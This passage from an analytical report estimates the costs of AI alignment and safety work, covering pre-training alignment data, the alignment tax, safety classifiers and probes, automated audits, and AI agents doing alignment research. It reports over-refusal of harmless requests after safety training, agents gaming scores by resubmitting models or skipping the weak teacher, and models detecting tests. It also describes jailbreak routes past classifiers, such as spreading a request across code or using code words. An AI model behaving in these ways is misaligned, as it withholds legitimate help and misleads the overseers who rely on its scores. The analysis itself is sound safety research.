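At least three causes could explain why so few examples were enough. First, Sonnet 5's search was targeted research, even though a model did it. Second, better general models made that search possible, and a more capable checkpoint may need fewer examples to learn a behavior. Third, Anthropic's earlier training may have already taught the model most of the behavior. Researchers could separate these causes by training both an old model and the new checkpoint on the 2,400 examples, then on 2,400 random examples from an older dataset. If the random examples worked equally well on the new checkpoint, careful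 selection would explain little of the result. In the team's experiments on small models, larger training sets did not improve the scores, which suggests that developers often collect more data than they need for a narrow goal.

### Putting alignment data into pre-training

Developers can also try to shape a model's behavior before post-training begins. In work that first appeared in January 2026, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data included added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. The researchers then asked the models how an AI assistant would act in thousands of situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

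The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. Removing text about AI from the training data instead lowered the rate only to 31%. The documents dealt with situations like those in the questions, which could have inflated the result. But the rate still fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which nobody had written documents.

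The advantage lasted through post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the other model 9%. The post-training data was mainly about misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about problems such as deception and the pursuit of power. Ordinary post-training might have done better with data on those problems. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

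The method costs very little at this size. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, so training on 1% more text adds about $400. Generating all 5.5 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model at 10% utilization would cost about $2,000. Paying people 10 cents a word to write the same amount, roughly 4 billion words, would cost $400 million. The idea came from targeted research, but the method was affordable only because cheap, competent models could write the text.

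Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the training that comes before post-training. Developers can therefore start from an existing model and test about ten versions for the price of one full run.

It is unclear from experiments at a single model size how the cost would grow for a larger model. If the documents always have to make up 1% of the text, a model trained on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would need 148 billion tokens of them, and training on them would add about $53,000. If 5.5 billion tokens are enough for a model of any size, training on them would add only about $2,000.

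### Measuring the alignment tax

None of these sums include lost capability. Researchers usually measure this part of the alignment tax by giving a model the same tests before and after alignment training, or by comparing two models that differ only in that training. They also count how often a model refuses harmless requests, because general benchmarks rarely reveal this problem.

Alignment training made InstructGPT better on some tests and worse on others. PPO lowered its scores on some public tests of reading and translation. But a version with 1.3 billion parameters did better on three measures than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* counts this as a compute-equivalent gain of more than 130.

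OpenAI greatly reduced the performance losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO step, but this took more compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that the reinforcement learning used about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training, while OpenAI's figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is 1.6%. If the added text explains the difference, most of the compute for InstructGPT's alignment went toward reducing these losses.

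Tice and colleagues report that adding the documents to pre-training lowered scores on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points on average. Making up that loss with more compute could cost far more than the alignment training. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues fitted to another benchmark, raising a score from 46% to 50% takes about 1.6 times the compute. For a $40,000 model, the extra compute would cost $24,000, compared with roughly $2,400 for writing the documents and training on them. This estimate is crude because the benchmarks differ, and it uses the largest loss that Tice and colleagues found.

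Making a model safer can cause it to refuse many more harmless requests, even when its general accuracy barely changes. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared ways of making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. On Llama 2 7B, one existing defense cut the average success rate of six attacks from 14.2% to 2.2%, while general accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. But on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share the model answered fell from 72% to 30%.

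Coalson and Hong's own method trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when the internal signals it previously relied on to do so are disabled. Nearly half of the 9,700 training examples are harmless requests, included so that the model keeps answering them. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, more than with any other defense that resisted the attacks well. This is some evidence that research has lowered the alignment tax for a given level of resistance. The evidence comes from the method's inventors, though, and attackers who know about the defense may find better jailbreaks.

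A method can also appear to have no tax because the test is too weak to detect one. Chen and colleagues, in their experiments on small models, reject a method only if the trained model's range of plausible scores lies entirely below the original's. With 500 questions and a score of about 70%, each range extends about 4 points in either direction, so a model could lose 7 points and still pass. Their capability tests cover only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so they would not detect a loss in another area, such as coding.

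It is therefore unclear whether the alignment tax as a whole has fallen since InstructGPT, because the measurements from 2022 and 2026 use different models, capability tests and standards of safety. A newer model might lose less capability because the training method improved, or because a more capable model is better at telling a dangerous chemistry question from a homework problem. To find out, a developer could apply the 2022 and 2026 methods to the same base model, train each version until it passes the same safety tests, and compare what the two versions can still do.

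## The cost of safeguards, safety tests and alignment research

Anthropic has published tests of several versions of one kind of safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, against similar attacks. This is close to the comparison that alignment training still needs. The classifiers are language models that monitor conversations with another model and stop answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

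Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of rules, called the constitution, that permits topics such as high-school chemistry and forbids others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They then used a model to generate training examples from the rules. One classifier checked users' requests, and another checked the answers token by token so that it could cut them off partway. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of real traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. An extra 23.7% on Anthropic's $2.38 billion bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026 would be about $560 million.

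In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with their exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. They built that classifier after finding that attackers could get past the original design by scattering a request across a computer program, or by having the model use code words that make sense only next to the request. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute than the original, so the reduction relative to the original is less than 40-fold.

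| System | Compute (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the original design. Anthropic also puts its overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version, a 24-fold drop. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model, so percentages for different models aren't strictly comparable. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR conference website gives only a 5.4-fold reduction because it describes the third system, which doesn't include the probe.

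Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt original refused 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The last step, which saved the most compute, raised refusals slightly.

The security results are less certain than the costs. In 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system, meaning an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. The data support the claim that the final system costs much less than the previous one and is about as secure, but they don't show that it is more secure.

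### Cascades and probes

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one:

> cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In the third system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so the next saving had to come from making it cheaper.

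A linear probe costs almost nothing because it reuses work that the guarded model has already done. As the model processes each token, its layers produce thousands of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

> score = σ(weights · activations + constant)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

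In the final system, the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, and a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's decides the outcome. With a first stage that is nearly free, the cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, a factor of 8. The 40-fold reduction (43-fold before rounding) breaks down like this:

| Source | Factor | Share in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Newer classifier models and more efficient ways of running them | 3.0 | 29% |
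| Adding a cheaper first classifier | 1.8 | 16% |
| Replacing that classifier with a probe | 7.9 | 55% |

Training the probe also took some invention, because the labels apply to whole conversations but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared beginning. Anthropic's researchers changed the training so that tokens the probe scores as harmless count for very little. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so a single odd word would not trigger a refusal. More attacks succeeded without these two changes.

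### Research or production traffic?

Most of the saving came from targeted research. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that putting a probe in front of a large classifier could cut its cost more than 10-fold with little loss of accuracy. The probe learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, so the method didn't depend on customers' conversations. Some of the costs they reported were illustrative because the real ones would have revealed details of Anthropic's models. Nobody had yet attacked the probes directly.

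Production traffic mainly showed how much compute Anthropic's safeguards save in practice. On a fixed collection of old attacks, a probe and a small classifier did better than the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic then ran the final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, which makes the saving 18-fold instead of 100-fold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers, so Anthropic may still benefit from the production run.

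The factor of 3 from newer models and software is harder to attribute. Anthropic would have wanted better small models and faster ways to run them even without classifiers. Experience serving customers probably contributed too, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of research.

Google DeepMind has found similar savings with its own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error were wide. Production traffic contributed directly here, because the harmless examples included users' conversations with personal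 details removed.

Even a probe can be expensive to train. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of the amount of activation data chips have to move. But probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. Ten suspicious tokens in a 10,000-token document make up only 0.1% of an average over the whole text. The researchers designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which let them keep training on short texts. Their methods still did little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

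Finding such attackers remains expensive. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's final system. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid human researchers for alignment ideas, that time would be worth about $260,000. Anthropic instead paid rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks, so its cost was probably different. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that developers need to repeat this testing regularly, because a system tuned only on automated tests can overfit to them. People also find faults that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. In tests of the first version, for example, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

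### What an automated audit costs

Developers also test a model's own behavior for tendencies such as deception. Anthropic says that doing this by hand often requires building environments, running models, reading transcripts and combining the results. Petri, the tool behind the audits of Claude Opus 4.8, automates much of this. A researcher describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

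The cost of an audit depends on how many tokens the three models process. If they process a total of 250,000 tokens at an average price of $5 per million, the audit costs $1.25. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend three hours building a scenario and reading the results would cost $450. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is large enough that developers can afford many more tests than before.

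They may need them, because rare behavior takes many attempts to find. If each audit independently has a probability p of producing the behavior, then the number needed for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once is

> ln(0.2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Chance of seeing the behavior in one audit | Audits needed | Cost at $1.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 15 | $19 |
| 1% | about 160 | $200 |
| 0.1% | about 1,600 | $2,000 |

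Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found a way to reduce the number of attempts. They tried to elicit four behaviors that had contributed to a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, and the rarest took most of the compute. They first ran each audit independently, then added a model that reviewed each batch of audits and suggested what to try in the next. This reduced the compute needed for an 80% chance of eliciting the rarest behavior by a factor of 2.2. The same saving would cut the cost in the bottom row of the table from $2,000 to about $900.

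The method resembles learning by doing, since later audits build on the results of earlier ones, but researchers had to design the review step first. The result covers only one behavior, and the same model was both auditor and target, so the saving could be quite different for other behaviors or models.

Safety tests are getting larger. Some models detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less informative. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. Running each new scenario 160 times would take 11,200 audits and cost $14,000 at $1.25 per audit.

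### AI agents as alignment researchers

In two studies in 2026, Anthropic's researchers had AI agents work out how to fix the kinds of problems that audits find.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to teach models more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes:

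> share recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (best possible strong model − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 50% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 57% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered 7/30 of the gap, or 0.23. Two human researchers reached the same share after spending seven days on four promising published methods.

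Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, about 800 hours in total. Each started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others, and they reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. If the two people had worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800. On that assumption, the agents achieved a much better result on a similar budget.

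The agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't seen, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so other ideas might have worked. The $18,000 bought a method that worked on two small open models, and the cost of finding one that works on a production model is unknown.

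In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open models. (A separate experiment produced the 2,400-example dataset for the larger Opus 4.8 checkpoint.) Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a shared survey of earlier research, and in each trial they could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five safety benchmarks, but the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The best method for each failure closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for giving in to users' mistaken beliefs to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

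Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw how each one scored. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also favors the agents. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would give people the same number of trials, which would take them far more than eight hours.

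The August study's price of $4 an hour covers only the agent's use of a commercial model. At that price, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. But the $4 leaves out the chips that trained the models, which April's $22 includes. Adding a chip that runs constantly at $3 an hour would raise the price to $7 an hour, which still leaves out the other models that checked the agents' work. The studies also used different agents on different problems, so the two figures don't form a trend.

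As in the NanoGPT speedrun, much of the agents' progress came from applying earlier research by people, which helped keep the agents' costs down. Of their methods for reducing the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% followed an approach published in 2023, and most of their methods against power-seeking used DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the best score on the first problem fell from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from a single run.

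The agents' methods also made the trained models worse at following precise instructions in all ten main experiments, a drawback not included in the hourly price. In five of these experiments, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points, but the check on capabilities was too imprecise to reject the methods.

Checking the agents' work may become the largest expense. In April, one agent skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each question. In August, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. If a person paid $150 an hour spent ten minutes checking each of the 1,601 attempts, it would cost about $40,000. The agents' use of the commercial model in the ten main experiments would have cost at most $9,600. Chen and colleagues had AI models do most of the checking,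 which is much cheaper but leaves people relying on those models. Anthropic concluded in April that evaluation could come to limit alignment research more than the supply of ideas does, and that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

### Why total spending can still rise

As with training, a developer's total bill can rise while unit costs fall, because more capable models need more safety work. In August 2026, after Anthropic investigated three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Chen and colleagues warned that some failures have no tests yet. These failures may be new in the most capable models, or may have seemed too minor to measure in weaker ones. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

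Long tasks make rare failures very expensive to find. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of runs and an agent costs $4 an hour. A developer needs about 160 runs for an 80% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Those runs cost about $110 if each takes ten minutes, but about $31,000 if each takes two days. Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest predicting which experiments will work before running them, so that developers pay for fewer long runs.

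The cost of monitoring grows with the number of dangers covered as well as with traffic. Anthropic's 1% overhead covers one group of weapons, and a developer that also wants to stop cyberattacks needs more screening. Additional probes use almost no extra compute, but checking the exchanges they pass on uses more. If classifiers for five kinds of misuse each passed on a different 5.5% of traffic and each added the same 1% overhead, the total would be about 5%.

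Containing the agents also takes compute and engineering work. In the August study, Chen and colleagues kept the hidden tests in a separate account that the agents couldn't read. One model reviewed the code for every method before it ran, and another checked that the written description matched the code. Agents with access to a company's real systems would need stronger barriers, which engineers would have to maintain as the systems changed. Slocum and colleagues say both compute and human effort already limit safety work.

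The unit cost of screening for misuse has clearly fallen, and the total cost of screening against the same weapons has probably fallen too. Anthropic's overall spending on compute and infrastructure grew 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. If its spending on serving customers grew at the same rate, a safeguard whose overhead became 24 times smaller would cost about a sixth as much in total as before.

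For audits and alignment research, there is evidence of individual savings but no series of comparable prices over time. Total spending on safety has probably risen, since developers now run more tests and monitor agents that work for longer with less supervision. This is an inference from the amount of work, because published compute totals cover all kinds of research and don't list safety separately.
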